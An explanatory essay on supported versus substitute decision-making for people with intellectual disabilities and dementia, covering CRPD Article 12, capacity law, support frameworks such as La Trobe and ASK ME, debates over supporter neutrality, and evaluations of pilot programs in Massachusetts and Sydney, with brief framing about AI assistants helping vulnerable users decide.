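# Designing AI assistants to support rather than replace vulnerable users' decisions

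## Supported, substitute and independent decisions

In supported decision-making, a person makes their own decisions with help from people they have chosen. These supporters help the person understand, weigh and communicate a decision. Disability organizations have promoted the arrangement as an alternative to guardianship for adults with intellectual disabilities, dementia, brain injuries or mental illness. In a guardianship, a state court gives one person authority to make personal or property decisions for another whose capacity is reduced, according to Hamilton's *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship*, an article for the US National Center for State Courts. Guardianship, called conservatorship in some American states, is the best-known form of substitute decision-making, the general term for arrangements in which someone else makes the decision for the person.

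Suppose that Ana, who has an intellectual disability, has saved $400 and wants to spend it on a weekend at the coast. Her brother thinks she should buy a winter coat and keep the rest. If Ana decides independently, she books the room. If her brother is her guardian for money matters, he decides. He may ask what she wants and may well pay for the trip, but he can also refuse, and a booking Ana makes without him may have no legal force. With supported decision-making, Ana asks a friend she trusts to go through the decision with her. They work out what would be left for the electricity bill and what the hotel charges for a cancellation, and the friend phones the hotel if Ana finds that hard. The friend may tell her the trip is foolish, but the decision is still Ana's.

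Guardians and supporters differ in who makes the decision, even though a kind guardian and a good supporter might reach the same result. Under American guidance, substitute decision-makers should now follow the person's preference rather than her best interest. But Hamilton points out that no formal mechanism ensures they have seriously considered her wishes, and once a court has removed her decision-making rights, she has no enforceable right to take part.

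### Capacity, and the standard for deciding

Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognizes. Mental capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh information and communicate a choice, judged for one decision at one time. In Ana's case, mental capacity concerns whether she can understand that money she spends on the hotel can't also go towards a coat. Legal capacity concerns whether the hotel must treat her booking as binding.

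Almost all legal systems make legal capacity depend in some way on mental capacity, according to Series and Nilsson's *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in a legal commentary on the UN disability convention. Status-based laws withdraw legal capacity because of a diagnosis, while outcome-based laws withdraw it when a choice seems unreasonable. The increasingly popular functional approach is based on how the person decides. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* of England and Wales, which takes this approach, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. She is not treated as unable to decide merely because her choice is unwise.

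Someone who decides on another person's behalf can go by the person's best interests, meaning what would be good for her as others judge it, or by her will and preferences, meaning what she wants and values. These standards overlap more than their names suggest. Under the English Act, anyone working out a person's best interests must consider her past and present wishes, her feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. But the decision-maker can still conclude that something else matters more than her wishes.

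### Article 12 and General Comment No. 1

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006. Under Article 12, states must recognize that people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life." States must also give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity, and provide safeguards that protect against abuse and respect the person's rights, will and preferences.

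The negotiators deliberately did not state in the article whether guardianship may continue. Series and Nilsson describe how an alliance called the International Disability Caucus wanted substitute decision-making abolished, while many governments wanted to keep it for exceptional cases. The chair asked the caucus whether any extreme cases required a guardian, and its representative replied that support could range from zero to 100 percent. When asked whether 100 percent support was simply substitute decision-making, the representative said that the caucus did not want to legitimize guardianship, and that a need for 100 percent would become 99 percent, then 98. Delegates eventually agreed on wording that each side could interpret in its own way. When ratifying the treaty, eight states, including Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making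 or guardianship in some form.

The UN body that monitors the treaty took the opposite view. In the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No 1* (2014), a regime counts as substitute decision-making if any of these is true:

- it removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision;
- someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will;
- the decision-maker goes by the person's supposed objective best interests instead of her will and preferences.

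States must abolish substitute decision-making regimes; offering support alongside them is not enough. The Committee also rejected every way of tying legal capacity to mental capacity, including the functional test, because authorities apply the test to disabled people in a discriminatory way and assessors presume they can accurately read the inner workings of a mind.

No state had entirely abolished substitute decision-making when Series and Nilsson wrote, and the Committee still opposes it. The Committee's 2025 findings, which the International Disability Alliance collected in *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025), include calls on Finland and Canada to eliminate substitute decision-making and on the European Union to press its member states to replace it.

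### Must all substitute decision-making end?

The best argument for abolition is about discrimination. Arlene Kanter, a disability law scholar, made it at a 2018 panel in London, which Craigie, Bach and colleagues (2019) wrote up in *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making*. She observed that people without disabilities are free to endanger themselves and others without state intervention until they break a criminal law. Defenders of functional tests reply that anybody can fail one, such as a patient with a fever or someone who is drunk. Series and Nilsson doubt that this comparison will persuade the critics, and it is weak, because nobody loses the right to marry over a fever and no court sends a man to live in an institution for being drunk. Disabled people also face these tests more often, because those who rely on others for care make their choices in front of other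 people, whereas an equally confused decision by someone who needs no care is likely to pass unnoticed.

Scott Kim, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the same panel that abolishing substitute decisions is impossible. He gave the example of a delirious patient who believes her doctors are impostors, and so does not believe they are offering a treatment that would save her life. If she cannot make the decision, someone else makes it for her, whatever the law calls it. Even if she is "allowed" to decide with support, someone else has decided to allow it, and someone else chooses and applies the rule for interpreting what she wants.

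Kim's argument is hardest to answer for people whose wishes nobody can establish, such as a patient in a coma. The Committee answers that where significant efforts to establish them fail, the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences must replace a judgment of best interests. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, describes how those around the person would reconstruct her likely choice from her behavior, her earlier statements and the context. Legal scholars call the result a facilitated decision, and it counts as support under the Committee's definitions.

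Michael Bach, another panelist, wants the law to include people with profound intellectual disabilities. But he said the idea that all of them could reach a specific legal decision with enough time and support "fails on a reality test," and he found it unclear what 100 percent support means. Under his own proposal, a person exercises legal capacity if she shows an intention, or if others can reasonably ascribe one to her, and supporters then turn it into a plan. The supporters may be the ones who have the understanding that the decision requires. Other philosophers have compared the interpreter to a prosthesis, so that the decision remains the person's own. Series and Nilsson think it unlikely that someone who recovered would see it that way. They add that admitting the interpreter decided is useful in practice, because the law can then hold the interpreter to a duty of loyalty.

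For people in this position, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that another person makes the decisions in practice, but they differ over what standard that person should follow and what to call the arrangement. They disagree more deeply about people who express a clear wish that others attribute to illness.

Graham Morgan, who works for the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland and has a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, spoke to the panel just after authorities had renewed his compulsory treatment order for the ninth year running. Given the choice, he would stop his medication, and his family and friends believe he would then very likely attempt suicide. While under the order he has bought a house, divorced and signed a book contract, so it takes away his decision about treatment but leaves him the others. He thinks this arrangement is right, and says that no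 form of support would have kept him alive during his last stay in hospital. He also cited a 2015 report by HUG, an advocacy group of mental health service users in the Scottish Highlands, in which 87 percent of the members consulted thought they needed compulsory treatment in some circumstances, though this is only one group in one region. People with experience of the system disagree about it too. Tina Minkowitz, who represented users and survivors of psychiatry in drafting the Convention, has written that she would prefer death to another round of forced psychiatry.

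Replacing best interests with will and preferences does not remove the problem, because a person can want incompatible things. Series and Nilsson cite the case of someone with severe anorexia who wants to live but does not want to eat. The psychiatrist George Szmukler would give her "will," meaning her deep and reasonably stable values, priority over a preference of the moment, however strongly she expresses it. This is plausible for anorexia, but it also allows others to look past what a person says to what she "really" wants. That brings back the inspection of minds that the Committee condemned and creates a new justification for coercion.

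Some advocates of universal legal capacity accept force in emergencies, as long as the same rule applies to everyone. The legal scholars Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake would let the state stop a person from jumping off a high building, because the harm is imminent and serious, but not impose medication or feeding. Minkowitz objects that no principle separates the permitted interventions from the forbidden ones.

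Kim seems right that the law must sometimes decide for some people. This does not justify guardianship as courts have practiced it, and Kim does not claim that it does. He wants capacity assessments to be as rare as possible, and he wants assessors to build support into them. He says a hospital should ask whether anyone has given a woman with dementia enough help to live at home before it asks whether she is competent to choose to go there.

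### Three legal forms

Legislatures have mostly mixed the two models. Under British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996), an adult can authorize a representative either to help her make decisions or to make them for her. The threshold is deliberately low enough that she can sign a standard agreement even if she is incapable of making a contract. The factors in assessing her capability include whether she can express approval or disapproval of others and whether she trusts the representative. The agreement does not take away her power to act for herself. The representative must consult her and comply with her current wishes "if it is reasonable to do so." Otherwise, the representative turns to wishes she expressed while capable, then to her known beliefs and values, and finally to her best interests. That final step would still fall under the Committee's definition of substitute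 decision-making. The Act was in force in this form in December 2025. It does not allow a representative to refuse psychiatric treatment for an adult detained under the province's Mental Health Act. In 2025, the Committee called for the repeal of that law's "deemed consent" provisions.

The United States has not ratified the Convention, and its rules on supported decision-making come mainly from the states. Most often, a state gives legal status to a written agreement between the person and her supporters. Texas was the first to do so, according to a survey led by Kohn, and Utah passed a comprehensive law in 2025. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* counts 39 states that formally recognize such agreements. Such totals depend on what counts as recognition. For example, *State Supported Decision Making Laws and Court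 Decisions* lists Wyoming as recognizing supported decision-making only as an aid that prevents discrimination in access to organ transplants.

These laws may also give the person little, and Kohn (2021), a law professor at Syracuse University, listed "no or minimal rights for individuals with disabilities" among their features. Resistance continues in Kansas, where the state's bar and bankers' associations opposed a bill that died in committee, and the Kansas Judicial Council then spent part of 2025 studying the subject. Lawyers' own rules, however, are moving away from guardianship. Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association revised its model rule on clients with limited decision-making skills after years of complaints that lawyers turned to guardianship first.

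In England and Wales, the legal test of capacity includes a duty to help. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help her have failed. The official notes, *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Commentary on Sections*, give as examples a setting in which she feels comfortable and an expert who helps her express her views. If she can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures, she legally counts as understanding it. The duty, still in force in April 2026, is a weaker tool than a named supporter, because she cannot use it to choose an ally whom a bank or a doctor must recognize, and if the help fails, someone else decides in her best interests.

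### Who counts as a vulnerable user

An AI assistant can do much of what Ana's friend does, including explaining a letter, setting out the options and drafting the message to the hotel. It can also steer her toward one option, or give her an answer that she treats as settled. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that American state laws on chatbots require operators to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm. Those requirements do not specify how an assistant should help someone decide.

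A vulnerable user is one whose condition or situation makes it harder to assess or resist influence on a particular decision. Vulnerability therefore depends on the decision and the moment. Ana may need no protection when choosing a weekend away but a lot when choosing a loan. An accountant whose husband died last week may be vulnerable to a salesman whose tactics she would normally recognize. A fixed label is also misleading for people with dementia. As De Sabbata describes, a person with dementia may seem lost one day and fully aware the next, and may state clear wishes once she is in a quieter room or hears the choice in simpler words.

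Disability advocates still have good reason to distrust the word "vulnerable". Calling someone vulnerable because she has a diagnosis repeats the status approach, in which a medical label replaces any inquiry into what she can do. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not allow anyone to establish a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition. Defining vulnerability by decision and situation meets the advocates' objection in principle, but it may not in practice, for the same reason that capacity tests are suspect. People looking for signs of vulnerability will look hardest at users who have disclosed a disability, and will find more signs among them than among users who never mentioned one.

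## What a decision supporter does

A decision supporter helps both before and after the person chooses. Duffield, Koritsas and colleagues (2016) list the supporter's tasks in *The role of supporters*, an information sheet for support workers published by Scope, an Australian disability organization. A supporter gathers information and presents it in a way the person understands, helps her work out the options and the benefits and risks of each, and makes a plan for carrying out the decision. They add that a supporter should know the person well and respect her decision "whether or not they agree with it."

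Ana's friend could do most of this by talking, because Ana knows what a weekend away is like. Someone who has lived in one house all her life may not be able to say whether she would like living elsewhere, and describing the alternatives won't help her much. Her supporter has to let her try them.

### Two versions of Jane's move

In *Support for Decision Making*, a practice guide from La Trobe University, Bigby and Douglas (2016) illustrate this with a woman called Jane. She is a composite of people from their research, so her story shows what they recommend but not how often it works.

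Jane has an intellectual disability and stays in the family home after her mother dies. She cooks for herself and greets the many people she knows at the local shops, but she has trouble with money, planning and household routines. In the first version, the house and garden deteriorate despite a list of reminders and regular help from a support worker. The neighbors complain to Jane's sister, and the worker refuses to visit because the house is hazardous. The sister applies to become Jane's guardian. Jane wants to stay, but her sister decides Jane would be better off living where other people can take care of her.

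In the second version, the support worker notices that Jane is finding the big house difficult and raises the idea of moving. Jane makes clear she is happy where she is. The worker, her supervisor and Jane's sister realize that Jane has never lived anywhere else. They take her to see new apartments in the neighborhood and to visit people from her drama group who live in group homes or shared units. She spends weekends in a small respite house, at a friend's unit and on her own in an apartment. After about a year, she rents out the house and moves into an apartment around the corner with support on call. Three years later, she and her sister decide that she will sell the house and buy an apartment in the same block.

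Jane leaves the house in both versions. In the second she knows what she is choosing, and because she rents the house out at first instead of selling it, she can still change her mind. The comparison makes the second version look a little better than it should, though, because her supporters start before the house becomes dangerous and have a year to spare. They also try only the alternatives to staying, when more help with cleaning and gardening might have let Jane remain at home. A worker who had privately decided she should move could have arranged the same visits.

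### The La Trobe framework

The guide sets out the La Trobe Support for Decision Making Practice Framework, which has seven steps, three principles and a range of strategies. The Queensland Public Guardian's *Making your own decisions with support* describes it as the first evidence-based framework for supporters, but adds that no single approach is best. Douglas and Bigby built the framework from a review of 54 papers and seven studies of their own, which covered 52 adults with cognitive disabilities and 75 supporters (*Development of an evidence-based practice framework to guide decision making support*, 2018). They judged the published research weak, with few large or rigorous studies. Two randomized trials of training in the framework were then still under way.

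The steps are as follows:

1. The supporter gets to know the person, including her history, skills, likes and dislikes, how her impairment affects her understanding, and how others in her life see her.
2. They describe the decision: how much else depends on it, who should take part, how long they have, and which limits everyone takes for granted but a supporter might challenge.
3. They explore what the person wants as widely as possible, leaving money and risk aside for the moment. Ellie, another composite, has a severe intellectual disability, does not use words, and had no experience of living anywhere else to draw on. People who knew her well listed what they had seen: she dislikes being around lots of people, likes walking, hates cars, and likes seeing her friend Edward now and again.
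4. They bring in the constraints and look for ways around them. Jane can afford one of the newer apartments only if she finds someone to share it, but she could live alone in an older one. Ellie depends on social housing, and there is more of it on the edge of the city, where there are also more walking tracks.
5. They settle how to make the decision. The person may be able to make it herself or jointly with her supporters, or a conflict or a serious danger may call for a formal process, such as an application for a guardian.
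6. They reach a decision that follows the person's priorities as closely as possible, and then deal with the further decisions it creates. Once Jane has decided to sell the house, she must decide how much to spend on making it look less run-down. The supporter goes back to the first step for each of these.
7. They put the decision into practice. Bigby and Douglas warn that decisions often falter here, because the supporter may lack the power or the resources to carry them out. Jane needs help with the contracts, for example, so that the new apartment ends up in her name.

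In practice the steps overlap and repeat, but supporters have a good reason to explore wishes before constraints. If a supporter starts with the budget, the person may never mention something she wants but can't afford, and then nobody looks for a cheaper way to get it.

The framework's principles are commitment, orchestration, and reflection and review. Commitment means the supporter has a relationship with the person and regards her as an equal with rights. The relationship need not be excellent. Orchestration means one supporter leads and draws in others who know the person in different ways. Edward and Ellie's case shows why this is necessary. Everyone at the institution where they lived could see that they enjoyed each other's company. When it closed, the government asked their families to decide where they would live. Edward's sister chose a house nearby and Ellie's sister chose the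 country town where she lived, so the friends now meet every two months.

Reflection and review requires supporters to examine their own values and their stake in the outcome. They must also explain how they know what the person prefers and what they did to find out. This is the framework's main protection against supporters mistaking their own wishes for the person's, but it relies heavily on supporters being honest with themselves.

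The framework's practical strategies include pitching information at the right level and checking that the person has understood it, explaining how small decisions can undermine a bigger priority, and dividing a task so that the person does the parts she can manage. Another strategy is "introducing and nurturing the seeds of ideas," which is hard to reconcile with the neutral stance that supporters are also meant to take.

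### Self-generated, shared and substitute decisions

Bigby and Douglas distinguish three ways a person can take part in a decision with support. The same person may use all three in one week.

In a self-generated decision, supporters share information and experience, and the person decides. For example, Jane's sister points out that a cheaper brand of tea would leave Jane more money for fruit, but Jane buys the expensive tea.

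In a shared decision, the person and her supporters decide together. The supporters help her weigh constraints and consequences that she may not fully understand, and if necessary they interpret her preferences. Edward, who does not use words, had some funding to meet people in his neighborhood. His support worker brought him photographs of a painting group, a yoga class, a bike club and other activities, took him to visit several, and watched how he reacted and how people there responded to him. Edward and his support worker went back over the photographs every week. After six months, "they decided" that Edward would join the drama group for a term.

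In a substitute decision, the supporter takes charge and may change what the person wants. This can be momentary, as when a car runs a stop sign and the support worker touches Jane's arm and tells her to stop. It can also be lasting. Jane's sister finds that Jane's savings are shrinking because she has signed up for services from telephone and door-to-door sellers and donated to many charities. Jane sees no problem, since she has enough money for food and the callers are nice to talk to. Her sister seeks an administration order, which gives someone else authority over a person's finances. They set up a monthly budget and put the rest of the money in an account that Jane can use only jointly with her sister.

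A supporter becomes a substitute decision-maker when she overrides or moderates a preference. The framework allows this if following the preference would cause serious harm or break the law, and the person does not fully understand these consequences. A person who understands and accepts the danger therefore keeps the decision. In a later summary for the Australian website Compass, Bigby gives the threshold as "severe, long-term harm." Even then, the supporter should look for the least restrictive alternative and stay as close as she can to what the person wanted. Jane's case shows how hard the test is to apply. She may not have understood how fast her savings were falling, but she had a reason for talking to the callers, and the new bank accounts did not address her need for company.

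The line between self-generated and shared decisions is less clear, and it matters more for the definition of a supporter. If a supporter helps without making the decision, Edward's worker was doing more than that, because he selected the pictures and judged what Edward's reactions meant. Bigby and Douglas acknowledge that a shared decision may resemble an informal substitute decision. There may be no alternative for someone like Edward, but calling the decision "shared" makes it easy to forget how much of it came from the worker. With Jane, who can speak for herself, the same label could hide a decision that her sister made.

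### The ASK ME model

The La Trobe framework takes time, and its developers designed it for people with intellectual disabilities or brain injuries, whose condition is broadly stable. They recommended further testing for dementia. Peisah, Sorinmade and colleagues (2013), in *Decisional capacity*, an editorial in a journal on the mental health of older people, had already proposed a shorter model for professionals. Its five steps form the acronym ASK ME:

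- Assess the person's strengths and weaknesses, such as holding information in mind, comparing alternatives, foreseeing consequences or communicating.
- Simplify the task to the decision that is actually necessary. A patient may only need to agree to give information to a care team, which is easier than understanding why she needs care.
- Know the person, including her long-held values and whether she still affirms them. Old wills and powers of attorney may show whom she used to trust.
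- Maximize her ability to understand, with pictures, extra time and a good moment, such as first thing in the morning or after dialysis.
- Enable her to take part, with more support for complex or serious decisions, and help her to communicate the decision and carry it out.

Both models require the supporter to know the person and adapt the information to her. ASK ME starts with her cognitive abilities and narrows the decision, whereas the La Trobe framework starts with her life and widens the range of options. A doctor can use ASK ME in a single appointment, but it would not have helped Jane much, because she lacked experience of other homes. A doctor who simplifies the question also decides what the patient is asked, and a patient who is asked only to agree to an assessment may find later that it has led to a place in a nursing home.

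Peisah and colleagues acknowledge that the model is impractical in an emergency. They also warn that some people with impaired planning and self-control respond so strongly to verbal and behavioral cues that a clinician can easily get them to accept a care plan. Such a person's agreement is weak evidence of what they want.

### What people with dementia and their families say

Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues (2019), in *A Real Bucket of Worms*, held 36 interviews in three Australian states with 25 people who had mild or moderate dementia and 32 family members. Most of those with dementia wanted to stay involved in decisions for as long as possible, but this did not always mean making the final decision. Sarah, 71, said she did not mind a decision going against her if others recognized she was still a person with wishes. Tony, 67, appreciated that his wife usually told him what she had decided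 for him and why. Nerium, 87, was relieved that her daughter had taken over many responsibilities, because she used to worry about getting things wrong.

These accounts suggest that support may succeed even when the person does not make the decision. Nerium had chosen to hand decisions to someone she trusted, and a supporter who kept returning them to her would be ignoring that choice. But Tony's arrangement, though courteous, is substitute decision-making. Some participants at first saw no difference between having help with a decision and having someone else make it.

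Families described repeating information, offering cues to prompt a memory, and discussing one topic at a time. A friend of one man waited for his lucid periods and confirmed his wishes three or four times. David, 63, liked it when his partner narrowed the choice of restaurants to two or three that would suit him. De Sabbata reports that several other studies also found that fewer options help people with dementia, who can feel overwhelmed by many. This conflicts with Scope's advice that supporters should explain all the possibilities. David's partner seems to have handled it well because she based the shortlist on places he already liked, but an outsider could not have told it apart from a shortlist of places she liked.

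Too much help can also be a problem. Josie, who has dementia, felt "bombarded" when her husband kept trying to explain what he meant. Chris found it distressing to always be "the no person" for his wife.

The idea of a supporter from outside the family alarmed many participants at first. Derek, 72, would not confide his innermost thoughts to an employee he did not know. But the researchers interviewed most of the people with dementia together with a relative, which probably made it harder to criticize families. Two of the four they interviewed alone, David and Tony, did not immediately think of family members as supporters, although both relied on their wives or partners every day. David's sister also had dementia, and he believed her children had taken over her decisions for their own benefit. He wanted an impartial third party and something like an ombudsman to review decisions. Chris,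 who called the risk of abuse "a real bucket of worms," could equally imagine a carer arranging things to suit himself.

### Advocates, advisers, interpreters and carers

Tony wanted highly qualified people who could comment on the problem at hand. Such people are advisers, who contribute expertise and may recommend an option. A supporter does not need to be an expert, but can find an adviser and help the person understand and question the advice.

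An advocate deals mainly with other people. Once Jane has decided to buy a flat, an advocate presses the agencies involved to act on her decision, while a supporter helps her with the next one. An interpreter works out what the person means. Ellie's support worker is interpreting when he holds up three shirts and judges from her expression that she would like the new color today. Supporters often have to interpret, but many of the people they support, including Jane, can say what they want.

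A carer looks after someone's health, safety and daily needs, and so has their own reasons to prefer some decisions to others. Barbara, an 85-year-old mother in the Australian interviews, described letting her son do things while "dancing around the edges trying to keep him safe." Families often do all these jobs at once. Jane's sister is her supporter and will also have to help if Jane's money runs out. Combining the roles helps because the people who provide daily care usually know the person best, but it also makes it harder for them to support a decision that frightens them.

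### Should a supporter be neutral?

Scope addresses this problem by asking support workers to stay neutral. Its *Dealing with challenges in providing decision-making support* (Duffield, Koritsas and colleagues, 2016) tells workers not to influence a person toward one decision "because of your own beliefs" or because it is what the worker would choose. It says a worker who can't avoid influencing the person should find someone else to support that decision. Flinders University's *Principles to guide supported decision making in behaviour support* also asks supporters to remain neutral.

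The argument for neutrality is that supporters have a great deal of power and often misuse it without noticing. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers on people with intellectual disabilities. In some of the studies, workers ignored their clients' suggestions, steered them to a particular answer, or offered a choice while already doing something else. In another study, many older people said they had retired because their carers asked them to. Paid workers stressed neutrality more than relatives and other unpaid carers, who often redirected choices they considered unsuitable because they believed they knew best. People also find it harder to ignore an opinion from someone they depend on. Ruby, a 67-year-old with dementia, told Sinclair and colleagues that if she did not more or less follow her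 supporters' suggestions, they might tell her to do what she wanted and then leave.

People First, an advocacy organization in Scotland, holds that "good support will challenge the individual" but never take away the right to decide. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, argues for this view with the example of someone who asks a friend for help deciding about a personal loan. If the friend only supplies the facts, asks what she wants and helps her get it, most of us would think the friend had done a poor job. A supporter who never challenges a disabled person gives her less than other people expect from their friends. Peisah and colleagues describe a similar failure in medicine. As doctors turned away from paternalism, many presented options and odds but withheld their recommendations for fear of influencing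 patients too much. This made coercion less likely, but many patients felt abandoned.

The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland, a public body, accepts that influence is often benign, but its guidance comes closer to informed consent. Craigie discusses the Commission's example of a young woman with a mild learning disability who befriends a group of tattoo enthusiasts. They tell her she can stay in the group only if she gets several large tattoos, which would leave her short of money for bills. The Commission recommends checking that she knows all the options and their advantages and disadvantages, and that she has a suitable place and enough time to think. This approach leaves little room for a supporter's own values and treats her much as a clinic would treat any other adult. But she may understand everything about tattoos and still agree to them because she fears losing her friends.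 Craigie notes that the recommended support does not include help with relationships or self-confidence.

Suppose Ana's friend privately agrees with her brother that she needs a winter coat more than a weekend at the coast. Following Scope, the friend would show Ana how much money the trip would leave her, check that she understands she may be cold this winter, and help her plan for that, without saying that the coat is the better choice. Under the Commission's approach, the friend would also offer her a quiet place and a few days to think. A supporter from People First might also tell Ana that the trip looks like a mistake and ask how she will feel about it in January. In all three cases, the supporter would then help her book the room.

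The approaches therefore differ less than their slogans do. Scope rules out influence from the supporter's own beliefs. The cold weather is a fact about Ana's situation, so a neutral supporter can still ask her a hard question about it. But neutrality works badly if Ana asks what her friend would do. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful, and she would probably guess the answer anyway. Craigie suggests that uninvited remarks such as "If I were you" may close down a discussion, which implies that a supporter may give an opinion when asked.

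How freely a supporter should disagree also depends on what the person risks by ignoring her. Ana can ignore a friend's opinion and go to the coast. If she relied on a support worker to get washed and dressed every morning, the same opinion from that worker could feel like an instruction and put pressure on her, even if the worker didn't intend it. A support worker who thinks the trip is foolish therefore has good reason to follow Scope's advice and ask someone else to help Ana decide.

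## What pilot programs of supported decision-making found

Pilot programs give some evidence of what supporters do in practice, which may differ from the guidance on neutrality, and of whether the people they support are better off.

*Supported Decision Making Pilot* (Pell and Mulkern) evaluated a pilot in western Massachusetts, the first of its kind in the United States. The Center for Public Representation, a disability rights law firm, ran the pilot with Nonotuck Resource Associates, which arranges shared living. A person in shared living typically moves into the home of a caregiver who receives a stipend. Nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities took part. Each chose between two and ten supporters, mainly relatives and live-in caregivers, and signed an agreement that named them. The supporters had an orientation but no training in how to help with a decision.

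Pilot staff and participants counted 72 decisions made with support between March 2015 and July 2016. Seventeen were about health or dental care, 15 were about money, and 13 were about social life and leisure. The rest included whether to speak at a conference and whether to buy a gun. The evaluators interviewed the nine participants, 15 of their supporters, the four Nonotuck care managers who worked with them, and four of the law firm's staff.

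One of the decisions shows how a supporter can help. A woman was considering surgery, and the surgeon dismissed her pain and told her she could die on the table, although the operation needed only a local anesthetic. He kept asking her "why" questions after her mother, one of her supporters, had told him the woman did not understand them well. Her mother raised the possibility of a second opinion, and the woman decided to get one. The second surgeon found that she had a cyst he could remove and did not need a bone fused. She chose to have the cyst removed, and the operation ended her pain.

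All nine participants described the experience as positive, and 13 of the 15 supporters thought it had improved the participants' lives. One participant liked that "my parents aren't so in charge of me anymore." In November 2015 a court ended one man's guardianship, and his parents, who had been his guardians, became his supporters along with his sister. Control over money changed less. All nine participants began and ended the pilot with a representative payee, who manages a person's Social Security benefits.

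The pilot left out the people for whom supported decision-making is hardest. All the participants used speech, and none had a severe or profound intellectual disability, though two had advancing dementia. The participants' families and guardians also had to agree. According to Pell and Mulkern's report on the first year, *Supported Decision Making Pilot* (2015), people at a planning meeting had advised the organizers to choose only participants with supportive families, to avoid legal fights. The report also discloses that Nonotuck's chief executive is the brother of the law firm's lead attorney on the pilot. The law firm commissioned the evaluation.

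### Options that were "all good"

Staff and supporters reported that the participants' preferences had prevailed in all 72 decisions. To test this, the evaluators asked the law firm's staff and the care managers whether any participant had made a decision that their supporters might think was against their best interests. They knew of three such decisions. One participant went to a class reunion and rode in a car with friends who had been drinking, after supporters had explained why this worried them, and everyone was fine. Another decided not to get glasses. A third chose to stay at a day program with friends, even though a manager there had wrongly treated this participant as a troublemaker.

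Three in 72 is a small number, possibly because most of the decisions were uncontroversial or because staff did not hear about every disagreement. Supporters may also have removed the contentious options before the participant chose, and the interviews contain some evidence of this.

Some supporters told the evaluators that they shaped choices to keep the person safe. One said she would support a decision "as long as not harmful," and a relative thought supporters were responsible for "safe, right decisions." A shared living provider called this a hard question. The provider tried not to interfere with the decision and to offer some options without overwhelming the participant, but added, "I educate and limit choices to all good." The participant then picked from those choices.

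Shared living providers talked about safety in this way more often than relatives did. Pell and Mulkern point to the rules for paid providers in Massachusetts, which require them to promote a person's freedom of choice, even where this involves some risk, and to make sure that nothing unreasonably endangers her safety. They warn that a supporter with both duties may restrict what the person hears without telling her. The provider had gone too far by Pell and Mulkern's list of dos and don'ts, which allows supporters to simplify the options but not to limit them to the ones considered good for a person with a disability.

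An evaluation that asks whether supporters respected a person's preference cannot reveal whether they narrowed the options before the person formed one. Suppose Ana had known only that she wanted to do something nice with her $400, and had asked a more cautious friend for help. The friend suggests a day trip, a new coat or a meal out, and never mentions that Ana could afford a hotel. Ana picks the day trip and enjoys it. If an evaluator asked, both would sincerely say that the friend had listened and that the decision was Ana's.

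Narrowing someone's options can be acceptable. David's partner also gave him a shortlist of restaurants, but it was based on what David liked, whereas the provider in Massachusetts chose options the provider considered good. David also knew there were other restaurants. The evaluation does not establish whether the woman in Massachusetts knew her supporter was leaving options out, or in how many of the 72 decisions supporters had narrowed the options this way.

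### Influence, abuse and monitoring

The care managers thought that supporters had mostly not influenced participants improperly. They described two cases that were hard to judge. One woman wanted to overeat but also wanted help controlling her appetite. She had asked her supporters to influence her, and they made "strong arguments" for healthier food, but she still sneaked food. The other case involved a man who wanted to go to a games day at his old high school, with tricycles and an obstacle course for young children. His mother thought this was wrong for his age and asked a state official to help find something more suitable, such as the Special Olympics. The evaluators could not tell whether he had wanted any help with appearing more grown-up, so his mother's influence is harder to defend than the arguments about food, which the woman had invited.

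Pell and Mulkern also report that no participant experienced abuse, neglect or financial exploitation as a result of having supporters. This is reassuring but weak evidence. It draws on the views of supporters, care managers and the law firm's staff, and a supporter who was exploiting someone would be unlikely to say so in an interview. The pilot was also too small to rule out even a common problem. If one in five people in such arrangements were abused over a similar period, a group of nine would still have about a 13 percent chance of including no victims.

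Some interviewees believed supported decision-making had reduced the risk of mistreatment. One care manager said that a participant's family had neglected and financially exploited her before she had a team of supporters. Others had seen guardians steal from the people in their care, and thought that several supporters could monitor one another.

Monitoring of supported decision-making (SDM) was limited. Care managers or nurses visited every participant each month, but some didn't ask about SDM. "I'm really not monitoring SDM," one care manager said. Another asked about it and kept a log of decisions, but was also a supporter for three of the five participants on their caseload, and so was partly monitoring their own work. The care managers also arranged the evaluators' meetings with participants and supporters.

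Participants were free to replace a supporter at any time, and one did after moving out of that supporter's home. But only six of the nine could name someone they would tell if they wanted a change. One participant, when asked about replacing a relative, said, "Sometimes, but not now, cuz we're family."

### When nobody is available to help

The participants in Massachusetts already had people who were willing to help, but most of those who joined a New South Wales government pilot in Sydney in 2013 and 2014 had no supporter lined up. Westwood Spice's *My life, my decision* (2015) is the independent evaluation of the Sydney pilot. Of its 26 participants, most had an intellectual disability, nine had a state trustee managing their money, and five had a public guardian.

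Sixteen participants found supporters, about half of whom were paid staff from services the participants used. Facilitators whom the government had assigned to explain supported decision-making and coach supporters acted as supporters for another six. The other four left the pilot without ever having a supporter. One woman dropped out shortly after her mother declined to be her supporter.

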